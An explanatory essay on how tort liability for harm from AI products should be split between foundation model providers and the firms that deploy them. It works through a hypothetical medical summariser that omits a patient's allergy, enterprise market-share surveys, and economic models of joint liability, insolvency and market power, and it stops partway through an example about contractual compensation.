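# Dividing liability for AI harms between foundation model providers and the firms that deploy their models

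## Model providers, deployers and the basic rules of liability

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other firms adapt or call from their own products. A handful of companies train the models that most businesses pay for, and far more businesses build on them, selling products such as coding assistants and hospital software. The provider is the firm that trains a model and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the firm that builds a product on the model and puts it to use. When such a product harms someone, a court has to decide whether the provider, the deployer or both should pay. The rule it applies also matters before any harm occurs, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to spend money preventing it.

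### One false summary

In a hypothetical case, a software company with thirty employees sells clinics a tool that condenses a patient's record into half a page. The company pays a much larger firm for access to a model instead of training its own. One patient's record mentions a severe penicillin allergy, but the summary lists no allergies. The doctor, short of time, relies on the summary and prescribes amoxicillin, a form of penicillin. The patient ends up in intensive care, and her medical bills, lost wages and other losses come to $100,000.

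The provider controlled the training, the safeguards inside the model and the documentation, including what it disclosed about errors on long texts. The software company chose the model and may have fine-tuned it, which means training it further on examples of good summaries. It also wrote the standing instructions sent with every record, decided how many records to test before selling, and designed the step at which a doctor reviews the output. A screen showing the original allergy entry beside the summary would have given the doctor a chance to catch the mistake. The clinic decided how much time its doctors had for this review.

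Sources use "deployer" differently. Under the EU's AI Act, the clinic would be the "deployer" because it uses the system, and the software company would be the system's "provider". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find that usage unhelpful and reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle, which adapts the model for a particular purpose. The clinic case uses the word in their sense.

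Reed and colleagues argue that no firm in such a chain has all the relevant knowledge. The firm that trained the model knows its limitations and known failure modes but not how customers will use it. Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the model in the settings where harm happens. Commercial secrecy keeps some knowledge from passing down the chain. Some risks also arise only from a combination of components. For example, a model that handles long records tolerably and an instruction to keep every summary under 150 words might each look harmless when tested separately. The paper concludes that placing all regulatory duties on one party would make it answer for things outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its cloud, funded the research. The argument also concerns regulation, which aims to steer conduct. Compensation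 also aims to pay the patient, and someone may reasonably have to do that whether or not they could have foreseen the error.

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) look at the same gap from the modifying firm's side. A company that fine-tunes a model can weaken its safety features without meaning to, and may lack the access to the model that it would need to notice. The original developer cannot foresee every modification. Williams et al. expect that regulators will have to make upstream developers guard against risky modifications, but warn that this could push those developers into restricting customers too much. Their main worries are cyberattacks, weapons and abusive images, so the recommendation applies only loosely to a wrong line in a medical summary, though the point about each firm's limited knowledge applies well.

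### How few firms supply the models

The software company would normally reach the model through an API, an interface that lets its program send text to the provider's computers, and would pay by the token, a short piece of text. Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, puts Anthropic's share of business spending on API access at 55 percent, OpenAI's at 31 and Google's at 9. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a stake in Anthropic, drew on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies.

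A rival investor, a16z, puts OpenAI first instead, with about 56 percent of what large companies spend on models, in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. a16z has invested in OpenAI, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. It also polled only 100 executives, at an earlier date than Menlo, and asked about all model spending rather than API access alone. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reports a survey of 162 enterprises in which 33 percent said they mainly build AI agents on OpenAI's platform, 24 percent on Google's and 11 percent on Anthropic's. The surveys disagree about who is ahead, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the top three in all of them.

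Market shares look different when measured by usage instead of spending, largely because of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In Menlo's figures, these models account for 19 percent of American companies' tokens but 4 percent of their spending, because they are cheaper. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news article on the Menlo report, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, 19 percent of tokens comes to roughly 4 percent of spending. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has about 12 percent of tokens and roughly half of all spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models.

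Competition authorities have mostly monitored the market and issued warnings. In July 2026 the French authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published *AI agents*, an opinion on programs that carry out multi-step tasks for users. It puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 84 percent in the market for agents offered to users, which is one step below the supply of models to deployers. Its discussion of firms that build on other companies' models is more relevant to the clinic case. According to the opinion, these firms depend on the provider contractually and technically, and adapting a model to a sensitive sector such as healthcare is itself a barrier.

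In 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned about more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few large technology firms, Silicon UK reported in *UK Regulator Flags Competition Risks Of AI Foundation Models*. British and European merger regulators reviewed several such partnerships and cleared them all unconditionally, according to Malloch, Green and Rudra in *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI*. The British authority's guiding principles included holding developers and deployers accountable for what their models produce, ITPro noted in *UK competition watchdog says it has “very real concerns”*. Such a principle does not determine what share of the damages each should pay.

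### Share is not the same as market power

A large market share often comes with market power, the ability to hold a price above cost or impose contract terms without losing most customers, but this may not hold in the model market. By Menlo's figures, Google's share of API spending fell from 21 to 9 percent in one year. The OECD, in *Artificial Intelligence markets*, calls the market "highly oligopolistic" but also describes leadership as contested. It reports that a model typically stays among the best available for its price for only a few months, and that quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. It adds that data on market shares are hard to obtain.

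Some deployers do leave their model provider. Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, was spending more each month on model access than on its whole staff. It replaced Anthropic's Claude with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V4 and reported savings of about 95 percent, according to *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (凤凰网, 2026). *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (eWeek) puts the saving at 90 percent. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made two Chinese models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by nearly half. However, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that many companies are experimenting with open models but few use them at scale. The models are more popular in highly regulated industries, which would include a good part of healthcare.

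*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, using records from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud. Three of its four authors work at Microsoft or Amazon. Open models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, yet closed models kept most of the usage. Weighted by usage, closed models had a 0.9 percent chance of changing price in a given week, against 10.5 percent for open ones. This looks like market power, but it could also mean that benchmarks miss something customers value, such as reliability or support, and the data don't show which explanation is right. More than half of firms relied on one model in any given month, and most of the others sent over 90 percent of their usage to a single model. A firm that uses one model is not necessarily stuck with it, as Lindy's case shows.

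The evidence from discount negotiations is also mixed. The Information reported in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* that Anthropic has taken a hard line with business customers who use up the tokens they bought, and that OpenAI has responded by being more flexible.

Providers seem to have some power over price, though rivals and open models limit it, and it probably varies a great deal between customers. The maker of the note summariser is likely to be in a weaker position, because it would have to repeat its clinical tests after any change of model, and saving a few cents per summary may not justify that. Even if providers competed hard on price, they could all offer small customers the same terms on who bears legal claims, and then switching would not get them better ones.

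A deployer that downloads an open model avoids the provider's prices and terms, but often has nobody upstream to share the damages. Chinese firms receive 89 percent of American companies' spending on open models, according to Menlo, and an injured patient may find it hard to collect from a foreign company that gave its model away.

### Dividing $100,000

Liability rules settle two separate matters: when a firm owes anything, and how several firms that owe share the debt.

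Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. If the rule applies to the software company, the company owes the patient $100,000 even if it tested the tool on ten thousand records. If it applies to the provider, the provider owes the same sum. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the software company never tested whether summaries preserved allergies, but the provider did everything a court would expect, the software company owes $100,000 and the provider owes nothing. If both took due care, neither owes anything and the patient bears the loss.

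When both firms are liable, the court needs a rule for dividing the damages. Suppose it assigns 30 percent of the fault to the provider, for failing to disclose a known weakness on long records, and 70 percent to the software company. (In a real case the clinic and the doctor would probably be defendants too, but leaving them out keeps the arithmetic simple.) Under proportionate liability, the provider owes the patient only $30,000 and the software company only $70,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient may collect the full $100,000 from either firm. The firm that paid then has recourse, which means it can claim the other firm's share from that firm. A provider that paid everything could demand $70,000 back from the software company.

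An indemnity changes the final split by contract. If the software company promised to cover the provider's losses from legal claims, the provider could recover the whole $100,000 instead of $70,000. The promise binds only the two firms, so the patient can still sue either.

All of this assumes that everyone can pay. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too little money or insurance to pay for the harm it causes. The table shows who finally bears the loss, excluding legal costs, when the software company can pay in full and when it has only $20,000.

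| Rule | Deployer can pay in full | Deployer has only $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, deployer only | Deployer $100,000 | Deployer $20,000; patient $80,000 |
| Strict liability, provider only | Provider $100,000 | Provider $100,000 |
| Negligence, both firms careful | Patient $100,000 | Patient $100,000 |
| Negligence, only the deployer careless | Deployer $100,000 | Deployer $20,000; patient $80,000 |
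| Both liable, proportionate | Provider $30,000; deployer $70,000 | Provider $30,000; deployer $20,000; patient $50,000 |
| Both liable, joint and several, with recourse | Provider $30,000; deployer $70,000 | Provider $80,000; deployer $20,000 |
| Both liable, joint and several, deployer indemnifies provider | Deployer $100,000 | Provider $80,000; deployer $20,000 |

Proportionate and joint liability divide the damages the same way in the end if the deployer is solvent. They differ only when the software company runs out of money, leaving $50,000 unpaid. The patient bears that loss under proportionate liability, while under joint liability the provider pays it, which raises the provider's bill to $80,000 even though it was 30 percent at fault.

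There are serious arguments for each way of placing the loss. Provider liability places it on the firm that can usually pay, and a single correction to a model can protect the customers of every product that runs on it. Those who favour deployer liability can answer that only the software company knew the tool would summarise allergies, and that a firm with nothing at stake will test less. Sharing the loss gives both firms a reason to take care, but it creates a dispute over percentages that neither the patient nor the court is well placed to settle. Market power affects all three approaches, because a provider that many deployers cannot easily leave may be able to pass its liability back to them by contract or in its prices. The problem is to find a division that pays the patient in full and still gives both firms reason to invest in safety when a few providers supply many deployers.

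## Economic theory: two firms that can both prevent harm

Economists who study accident law usually judge a liability rule by the sum of the harm from accidents that still happen and the money people spend on preventing them. Compensation affects this total only by changing how much care the firms take. A dominant supplier's pricing would complicate the analysis, so we assume for now that many providers compete to sell models and none can dictate its terms.

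### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, proposed that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Feldman and Frost (1998), in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules*, give the example of an accident with an expected cost (its cost multiplied by its probability) of $100. The injurer could prevent it entirely for $30 and the victim could do so for $25. It is cheapest for the victim alone to act, so the victim should bear the loss. To apply this rule, a court would only have to compare the two prevention costs. Feldman and Frost knew of no legal system that used the rule in this pure form.

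The same reasoning applies to a provider and a deployer when either firm could remove the danger alone. Suppose the software company could copy the allergy list from the record into every summary for $25 a clinic, and the provider could train the error out of its model for $30 a clinic. The software company should then pay for any harm caused by an allergy missing from a summary.

But most precautions remove only part of a danger. Extra training makes omissions rarer, and a screen showing the original allergy entry catches some of those that remain. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia survey of liability rules, confine Calabresi's rule to accidents that one party can prevent alone. Where both need to take care, holding only the party with the lower prevention costs liable gives the other no reason to take care.

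Calabresi and Melamed (1972) also argue, in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, that when nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should go to the party that can most easily induce the right one to act. If it is unclear whether a precaution is worth its cost, the party best placed to judge should bear the loss. This advice does not settle the clinic case either. Feldman and Frost point out that one large company can analyse a risk once for many customers, which favours making the provider liable for errors that appear in every product built on its model. But the software company knows far more about what a missing allergy does to a patient.

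Suppose each clinic that uses the summariser has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of the $100,000 injury, so the expected harm is $100 per clinic. The provider can train the model further on long records, which costs $20 per clinic and cuts expected harm by $40. The software company that deploys the model can build the allergy screen, which also costs $20 and cuts expected harm by $30. The total cost of care and remaining harm is $100 if neither firm acts, $80 if only the provider does, $90 if only the software company does, and $70 if both do, so both precautions are worth taking. The provider is the cheaper avoider because it removes more harm for the same money. But if it alone is liable, the software company never builds the screen, and the total stays at $80.

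### When the division makes no difference

Under some conditions the two firms will reach $70 however the law divides the loss between them. Suppose the provider bears 40 percent and the deployer 60 percent. Further training would save the provider only $16 in damages, so it would not spend $20 on the training unless the deployer contributed. The same training would save the deployer $24, so the deployer would be willing to pay the extra $4 or more that the provider needs. The allergy screen would save the deployer $18 and the provider $12, so a discount of $2 or more from the provider is enough to get the deployer to build it. If the deployer bore the whole loss, it would pay up to $40 extra for a model that costs $20 more to produce, and it would build the screen without a discount.

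This applies Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient arrangement whatever the law's starting point. Calabresi and Melamed warn that this condition is very demanding, because it requires perfect knowledge and negotiation without obstacles or costs.

The firms need not haggle over each precaution if prices do the work. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, shows that the liability rule does not matter when customers know the risk that each seller presents, because they avoid a dangerous seller or insist on a lower price. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, set out the assumptions more exactly:

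- Buyers can see the seller's care before they buy, and a court can verify it afterwards.
- Buyer and seller know equally much, or equally little, about the likelihood and size of the harm.
- The seller learns nothing privately between the sale and the accident.
- The cost of care rises in proportion to the quantity sold.

A seller in this position bears the whole cost of harm under any liability rule. It pays its own share of the damages directly and the buyer's share through the lower price the buyer offers. Only litigation costs depend on the rule, so Daughety and Reinganum conclude that having no liability at all would be best in such a market.

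That last conclusion doesn't apply to the clinic case, because Daughety and Reinganum's buyers are also the people who get hurt, while the patient buys nothing from the provider or the software company. If neither firm were liable, neither would have a reason to pay for the other's precautions, and the patient would bear the full $100 loss. The division of liability between the two firms is irrelevant only if together they are liable for the entire loss.

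The market for models also falls short because the two firms cannot easily check each other's precautions. In Shavell's example, a city's restaurant customers know the average risk of food poisoning but cannot tell which kitchens are safer. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals, so no restaurant spends more. A provider that halves its error rate on long records has a similar problem if customers can't measure the improvement. The software company can learn something about a model's quality by testing it, but an error that occurs once in several thousand records will probably not show up in a test on three hundred. The provider also cannot easily check what the doctor sees on the screen.

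### Why a fixed split fails

Now suppose the firms can neither observe each other's care nor contract over it. Each compares the $20 cost of its precaution with its share of the saving. The provider acts only if it bears at least half the loss, because half of $40 is $20. The deployer acts only if it bears at least two thirds, because two thirds of $30 is $20. These shares add up to more than the whole loss, so no fixed split induces both firms to act.

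| Provider's share of the loss | Provider's saving from $20 of care | Deployer's saving from $20 of care | Who takes care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $30 | Deployer | $90 |
| 30% | $12 | $21 | Deployer | $90 |
| 40% | $16 | $18 | Neither | $100 |
| 60% | $24 | $12 | Provider | $80 |
| 100% | $40 | $0 | Provider | $80 |

A court that compromised by assigning the provider 40 percent of the liability would get the worst result in the table. Making either firm fully liable is better, and making the provider fully liable is best, though it still wastes $10 per clinic.

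A fixed split can still lead both firms to take care when care is a yes-or-no choice. If the provider's training cost $10 instead of $20, a 30 percent share would be enough to induce it, and the deployer would still act with the remaining 70 percent. Firms may still take precautions under shared liability when those precautions cost very little relative to the harm they prevent.

Many precautions come in adjustable amounts, though, and then no fixed split of the loss leads both parties to take the right amount of care. The software company can test its tool on a hundred records or on ten thousand, and each extra test prevents less harm than the one before. It should stop when one more test costs as much as it saves. Schäfer and Schönenberger write the total cost as c(x) + c(y) + d(x, y), where x and y are the two parties' levels of care, c is the cost of care and d is the expected harm. The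 total is lowest when each party's last unit of care costs as much as the harm it prevents, which for the first party means c′(x) = −dₓ. A party that bears a fixed fraction f of the loss stops at c′(x) = −f·dₓ instead, which is too early unless f is 1, and f cannot be 1 for both parties.

Bengt Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) identified the same obstacle in the workplace, where an outsider can observe a team's output but not each member's effort. Border's lecture notes on the result (2004) prove that no way of sharing out the whole output leads every member to work efficiently. To work hard enough, each member must gain a full dollar from every extra dollar he or she produces, which is impossible for two or more people because their shares have to add up to one dollar. The proof also covers sharing rules with sudden jumps, such as bonuses. When output drops and nobody knows who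 slacked, everyone's pay has to fall by enough to deter each member, and those cuts add up to more than the lost output. For the two AI firms, avoided harm takes the place of output.

Holmstrom's solution is to let the payments add up to something other than the output. In Border's version, every member receives a bonus if the team hits its target and nothing if it misses, and no member gets what is left over. The equivalent in liability law would be to charge each firm the full harm. The provider would then save $40 by spending $20 and the deployer would save $30, so both would take care, and together they would pay $60 for the remaining $30 of harm. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, describe a related proposal by Miceli and Segerson, under which each wrongdoer pays for the additional damage it causes and the payments again exceed the victim's loss. If the excess went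 to the patient, she would profit from being hurt, so the state would probably have to collect it.

### Shifting the loss to a careless firm

Holmstrom's obstacle arises only when nobody can observe individual effort. After an accident, a court can sometimes find out what a firm did, and this is enough to solve the problem without charging anyone double. For example, the provider could be strictly liable for the whole harm unless the deployer was negligent, in which case the deployer would bear the loss.

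The deployer can build the screen for $20 and owe nothing. If it skips the screen, it owes $60 when the provider has been careful and $100 when it hasn't, so it builds the screen whatever it expects the provider to do. The provider, expecting a careful deployer, can spend $20 on training and pay for the remaining $30 of harm, or skip the training and pay $70. It does the training, and the total cost of precautions and harm falls to $70. The payments to patients equal the harm.

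The reverse rule also works. If the deployer is strictly liable unless the provider was negligent, the provider spends $20 to avoid paying at least $70. The deployer then pays $50 with the screen or $60 without it, so it uses the screen. Schäfer and Schönenberger reach the general result for an injurer and a victim, where the rule is called strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence. Here the second firm takes the victim's place. The two versions differ in which firm pays for the $30 of harm that neither can sensibly prevent.

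Ordinary negligence can also induce both firms to take care, but it leaves that $30 with the patient. In Shavell's analysis, it also makes the product too cheap. In his example, taxi drivers who meet the legal standard of care don't pay for the pedestrians they still hit, so fares leave out the cost of those accidents and people take too many taxis. Clinics might similarly use a cheap summariser on records that a doctor should have read in full.

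The negligence result depends on how much a careless firm must pay when the other firm is careful. Kornhauser and Revesz find that both firms take due care if a careless firm must pay for all the harm its carelessness caused, and that care falls short if it pays only a proportionate share. In the clinic example, a deployer that skipped the screen and owed only 30 percent of the remaining $60 would pay $18, which is less than the $20 cost of building the screen.

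To shift the loss correctly, a court must know what the screen would have cost, how much harm it would have prevented alongside a careful provider, and whether the deployer used it. The court doesn't need to examine the provider's conduct, which is a reason to place strict liability on the firm whose precautions are harder to judge from outside and to hold the other firm to a standard of care. A judge can probably understand a missing allergy screen more easily than a decision about training data, which would favor strict liability for providers. But a provider's published test results might be easier to assess than the working habits of several hundred clinics, which would favor strict liability for deployers.

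The rule still works even if the court makes a fair number of mistakes. If the court misjudges careful and careless deployers alike 40 percent of the time, a careful deployer expects to pay $32 ($20 for the screen and $12 in undeserved damages), while a careless one expects to pay $36. The deployer therefore still chooses care, and the provider still finds its training worthwhile. If the court is wrong half the time, the deployer gives up on the screen. The rule tolerates much less error if a negligent deployer owes only the extra $30 that its carelessness caused. At the same 40 percent error rate, a careless deployer would then expect to pay $18, which is less than the cost of the screen.

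A standard set at the wrong level does more damage than occasional errors of fact. If courts are satisfied by a line telling doctors to check the original record, a deployer will add the line and stop there. When the standard is uncertain, according to Schäfer and Schönenberger, firms tend to spend more than the law requires if the uncertainty is small, to be safe, and less if it is large.

### Deployers that cannot pay

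These results no longer hold if the deployer is judgment-proof. If the software company has only $20,000, it can pay at most a fifth of a $100,000 loss. Under the rule that shifts the loss to a careless deployer, skipping the screen now costs it $12 instead of $60, so it skips the screen. The provider is not liable because the deployer was negligent, so it skips the training too. Expected harm goes back to $100, and patients bear $80 of it.

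Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study this problem for products whose users injure third parties. Their main example is guns, but their setup also fits a deployer using a model. Competing manufacturers choose how much to spend on safety, and users can see how safe a product is before they buy it. Users then choose how carefully to use the product, and the manufacturer can neither observe nor control that choice. Each accident causes damage d, and the user has assets w.

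Hay and Spier find that users alone should be liable when they can pay in full for the harm. A user who expects to bear the whole loss takes proper care, pays extra for a safer product, and buys the right quantity because accident costs are part of the cost of using the product. Manufacturer liability would only weaken the user's own care. The argument for deployer liability is strongest here, but it assumes that deployers can judge a model's safety and that providers cannot monitor how deployers use it. If the reverse were true, the same logic would favour placing the loss on the provider.

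When users cannot pay in full, the best of the strict liability rules makes the user pay first, up to the smaller of d and w, and the manufacturer pay the rest. Hay and Spier call this residual-manufacturer liability. If only the user is liable, and the user is the software company with $20,000, neither firm takes care, because the company would pay at most $8 extra for training that costs $20. If the provider covers the shortfall, it bears 80 percent of the harm and training saves it $32, so it does the training and the total falls to $80. The deployer still doesn't build the screen, and no strict liability rule can make it do so when its assets are so small. The payments are the same as under joint and several liability where the deployer has indemnified the provider.

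Hay and Spier also show two ways residual liability can go wrong when users differ. The first is that too few people buy the product. In their example, a product costs $10 to make and has 100 potential buyers. Of these, 99 cause no harm and value the product at $12.99 each. The other causes $300 of harm, has no assets, and values the product at $310.01. Everyone should buy it, since even the harmful buyer values it at one cent more than the combined cost of production and harm. Under user liability the price is $10 and everyone buys, for a net benefit of about $296. Under residual liability the manufacturer has to add the average harm of $3, which makes the price $13. The 99 safe buyers leave, the price rises to $310, and only the harmful buyer remains, for a net benefit of one cent.

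The example is extreme, but residual liability does reduce output too far when safe users are more sensitive to price than dangerous ones. If dangerous users are the more price-sensitive group, the rule does better than user liability, though the price is then slightly too low. For AI models, a surcharge for medical errors could drive away firms that write marketing copy, unless the provider can charge the two groups different prices. Hay and Spier assume that manufacturers can't tell their customers apart. A provider that serves its model through an API has a better chance of doing so than a gun maker, at least where its contracts let it look at how customers use the model.

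The other distortion concerns safety, and it arises when manufacturers can't tell which users are able to pay damages. If solvent users bought the same product as insolvent ones, they would pay for liability twice, through a price that covers the insolvent users' accidents and again when they cause an accident themselves. Manufacturers therefore compete for solvent users by offering a product that is safer than it needs to be and too expensive to attract anyone who doesn't expect to pay damages. Insolvent users get a product with the right level of safety. User liability alone is then better if few users are insolvent, and residual liability is better if many are. The distortion disappears when manufacturers can see which users are solvent, so a provider could avoid much of it by asking deployers for proof of insurance.

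Hay and Spier's model leaves out legal costs, though they note that pursuing the manufacturer makes sense only if the unpaid damages are large enough to justify another lawsuit. The model also assumes perfect competition and a single manufacturer. They ask whether the makers of the fertiliser, the seller of the diesel fuel and the company that rented out the truck should all have paid for the Oklahoma City bombing, but leave the question open. An AI product may similarly combine a model, a cloud service and medical data from three different companies.

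Residual liability also works only if the provider has enough money. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect between two firms that dump waste in the same landfill. If one has no assets, joint and several liability leaves the other with the entire bill. A rich firm then takes more care. A firm of middling wealth may expect any accident to bankrupt it and stop taking care as well, whereas under proportionate liability it would owe less and still have reason to take care. Making the provider pay the shortfall therefore makes more sense for a large AI company than for a start-up that trains small models, though a big enough disaster could bankrupt even a large company.

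### Are deployers always the cheapest avoiders?

Some opponents of provider liability argue that the firm using a model can nearly always prevent harm more cheaply than the provider. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this case for finance in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, published in The Regulatory Review. He was responding to a US Senate bill that would make providers liable when customers used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A broker has a compliance team and knows how it is using the model. Even an individual investor, Solowey argues, can buy legal advice about one planned transaction more cheaply than a provider can guard against every possible violation. He adds that plaintiffs would sue the provider because it has more money, so it would regularly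 pay for other people's misconduct.

The argument is convincing for securities violations. These depend on details of a transaction that the broker knows and the provider doesn't, and a registered firm can usually pay at least part of what it owes. To prevent such violations itself, a provider would have to learn the rules of every industry its customers work in.

This argument is much weaker for errors that originate in the model and appear in many products. Suppose 1,000 deployers rely on a model that drops items from long lists. If each spends $20 to work around the fault, the total is $20,000. A provider that could fix it for $5,000 would be the cheaper avoider, even though $5,000 is far more than any single deployer would spend. Solowey compares one user's legal bill with the cost of a provider's entire compliance programme, but the provider's cost should first be divided among all the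 customers it protects.

The claim also assumes that only one firm needs to prevent harm. In the $100 example, the total cost is $70 when both firms take care, $80 when only the provider is liable, and $90 when only the deployer is liable and cannot judge the model's safety. A deployer that is the cheapest avoider may still not respond to liability if it has too little money to pay damages. Solowey's worry about deep pockets is fair when the deployer can pay, but Hay and Spier's rule already addresses it, because the provider pays only what the deployer cannot.

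Providers are not always the cheapest avoiders either, for similar reasons. A provider cannot learn from training its model that one customer has limited every summary to 150 words. If summaries of long records omit allergies in every product built on the model, the provider can probably prevent the omission more cheaply, but if this happens only in the product with the word limit, the software company can.

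## Economic theory: what market power changes

The case for making providers pay has rested so far on the assumption that they compete and sell at cost. A provider with market power charges more than cost, so some deployers that would gain from using its model do without it. If the provider also expects to pay damages, it raises its price again and loses more deployers.

Market power does not in itself make a seller careless. Geistfeld's (1997) survey, *Products Liability*, explains why this holds when buyers know the risk. If a monopolist skips a dollar of worthwhile safety, its buyers expect more than a dollar of extra accident costs and cut what they will pay by that amount. The monopolist earns more by selling a safe product and overcharging for it. Daughety and Reinganum's benchmark gives the same result, with monopolists and competitive firms taking equal care and differing only in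 how much they sell. Liability rules start to matter when buyers misjudge the risk or do not bear it.

### When buyers overlook the risk

*Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power* (Polinsky and Rogerson, 1983) compares liability rules for products whose buyers underestimate the harm. Strict liability is best if sellers have no market power. Negligence is better if they have enough of it, and no liability may be best if they have even more.

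For example, suppose buyers will buy q units at a price of 100 − q dollars. Each unit costs $20 to produce and causes $20 of expected harm, which buyers ignore. The seller can cut the harm to $10 a unit by spending $4 a unit on care.

Competitive sellers charge their unit cost, c, and sell 100 − c units. A monopolist sells half as many, (100 − c)/2, because to sell one more unit it has to lower the price of all the others. Under strict liability, c is $34, which covers $20 for production, $4 for care and $10 for the remaining harm. Under negligence, the seller takes care and owes nothing, so c is $24. With no liability, it takes no care, so c is $20. Welfare in the table is the value buyers get from the product, minus the cost of production, care and harm.

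| Rule | Monopoly: price | Monopoly: units | Monopoly: welfare | Competition: units | Competition: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $67 | 33 | $1,634 | 66 | $2,178 |
| Negligence | $62 | 38 | $1,786 | 76 | $2,128 |
| No liability | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | 80 | $1,600 |

With care, each unit costs society $34, including $10 of harm, so the right number to sell is 66. Competitive sellers sell 66 under strict liability but 76 under negligence, because the price then leaves out the $10 of harm. The monopolist sells far too few under either rule, but it comes closer to 66 under negligence because buyers who overlook the harm buy more, which offsets part of the effect of its overcharging.

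Now suppose the same $4 of care cuts harm only to $15. That care is still worthwhile because it prevents $5 of harm. But under monopoly, strict liability now yields about $1,395, negligence $1,596 and no liability $1,600. Polinsky and Rogerson explain that a seller facing no liability takes too little care, but the extra output can more than make up for this.

Few markets for models look like a monopoly, and enough competition reverses the ranking of the two rules. If three equal sellers each decide how much to supply, taking the others' output as given, they sell three quarters of the competitive quantity. In the original example, negligence then yields $2,138 and strict liability $2,042. Under this kind of competition, strict liability comes out ahead only with fourteen or more sellers. If the sellers instead undercut one another's prices on identical products, two are enough to produce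 the competitive result. With three leading providers, either rule could therefore come out ahead, depending on how hard they compete on price.

### Harm to strangers

The calculation is the same when the people harmed are not the buyers. Buyers ignore harm they don't bear when deciding how much to pay, just as they ignore harm they don't know about. A deployer that expects no claims from patients won't pay less for a model because it might harm them, even if it knows the model's faults well.

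*Socially Optimal Liability Rules for Firms with Natural Monopoly* (Tsuneki 2009) applies this to a market that one firm can serve most cheaply because its fixed costs are so large. In its model, regulators or the threat of new rivals hold the price down to average cost, so the firm makes no monopoly profit. The price still exceeds the cost of one more unit because it also covers fixed costs. Negligence is then better than strict liability whenever the fixed cost per unit sold is at least as large as the expected harm per unit. When the fixed cost per unit is smaller, either rule can be better, and greater harm weakens the case for negligence. Training a foundation model is a very large fixed cost, and serving one more customer is cheap by comparison, so this model may describe providers better than the monopoly example does.

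In the monopoly example too, the better rule depends on the size of the harm. Strict liability does better than negligence once the harm that remains after care exceeds about $51 a unit, more than twice the cost of production. Market power is therefore a poor reason to spare a provider from liability for uses where a rare failure would be disastrous.

The extra output under negligence also leaves third parties worse off. In the example, switching from strict liability to negligence raises the monopolist's profit from $1,089 to $1,444 and gains its customers about $178, but the people who are injured lose $380. Total welfare rises by about $152, though most people would hesitate to make injured patients subsidise software sales.

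The gain also disappears if someone else has to compensate the patients. Suppose the provider is liable only for negligence, and a solvent, well-informed deployer must pay for the remaining $10 of harm. The deployer then offers $10 less for each unit. The provider sells 33 units, exactly as under strict liability, and welfare returns to $1,634. So the argument from market power supports deployer liability only when the deployer does not take the full loss into account, because it lacks the money to pay or misjudges the risk. Otherwise, output is the same whichever firm pays.

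A more direct reply is that competition policy is the proper remedy for high prices. Geistfeld argues that if market power leads sellers to supply unsafe products, antitrust law is probably the better way to deal with it. The numbers support extending this point to output. Replacing the monopoly with competition under strict liability would add $544 of welfare, while switching the monopolist to negligence adds only $152. If competition then arrived, the negligence rule would reduce welfare by $50. A court could hardly keep adjusting the rule to the market, particularly for models, where the OECD found that leadership typically lasts a few months. However, while competition policy can stop providers from colluding or shutting out rivals, it cannot make training cheap, and in Tsuneki's market the price is too high even without any abuse.

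### Accepting or disclaiming liability by contract

A seller may also promise compensation in its contract, whatever the law requires. In *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, Hua and Spier (2020) study when a seller with market power would make such a promise. In their model, buyers differ in how often they have accidents and how much they value the product. The seller cannot tell them apart, so it uses compensation partly to charge different buyers different amounts.

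Suppose a provider has equal numbers of low-volume and high-volume deployers and must offer them all the same contract. A low-volume deployer values a year's access at $100 and expects one model error, which would cost it $10. A high-volume deployer values a year's access at $150 and expects four errors, which would cost it $40 in total. The provider can halve everyone's errors for $8 per deployer, which would prevent an average of $12.50 in losses per deployer.

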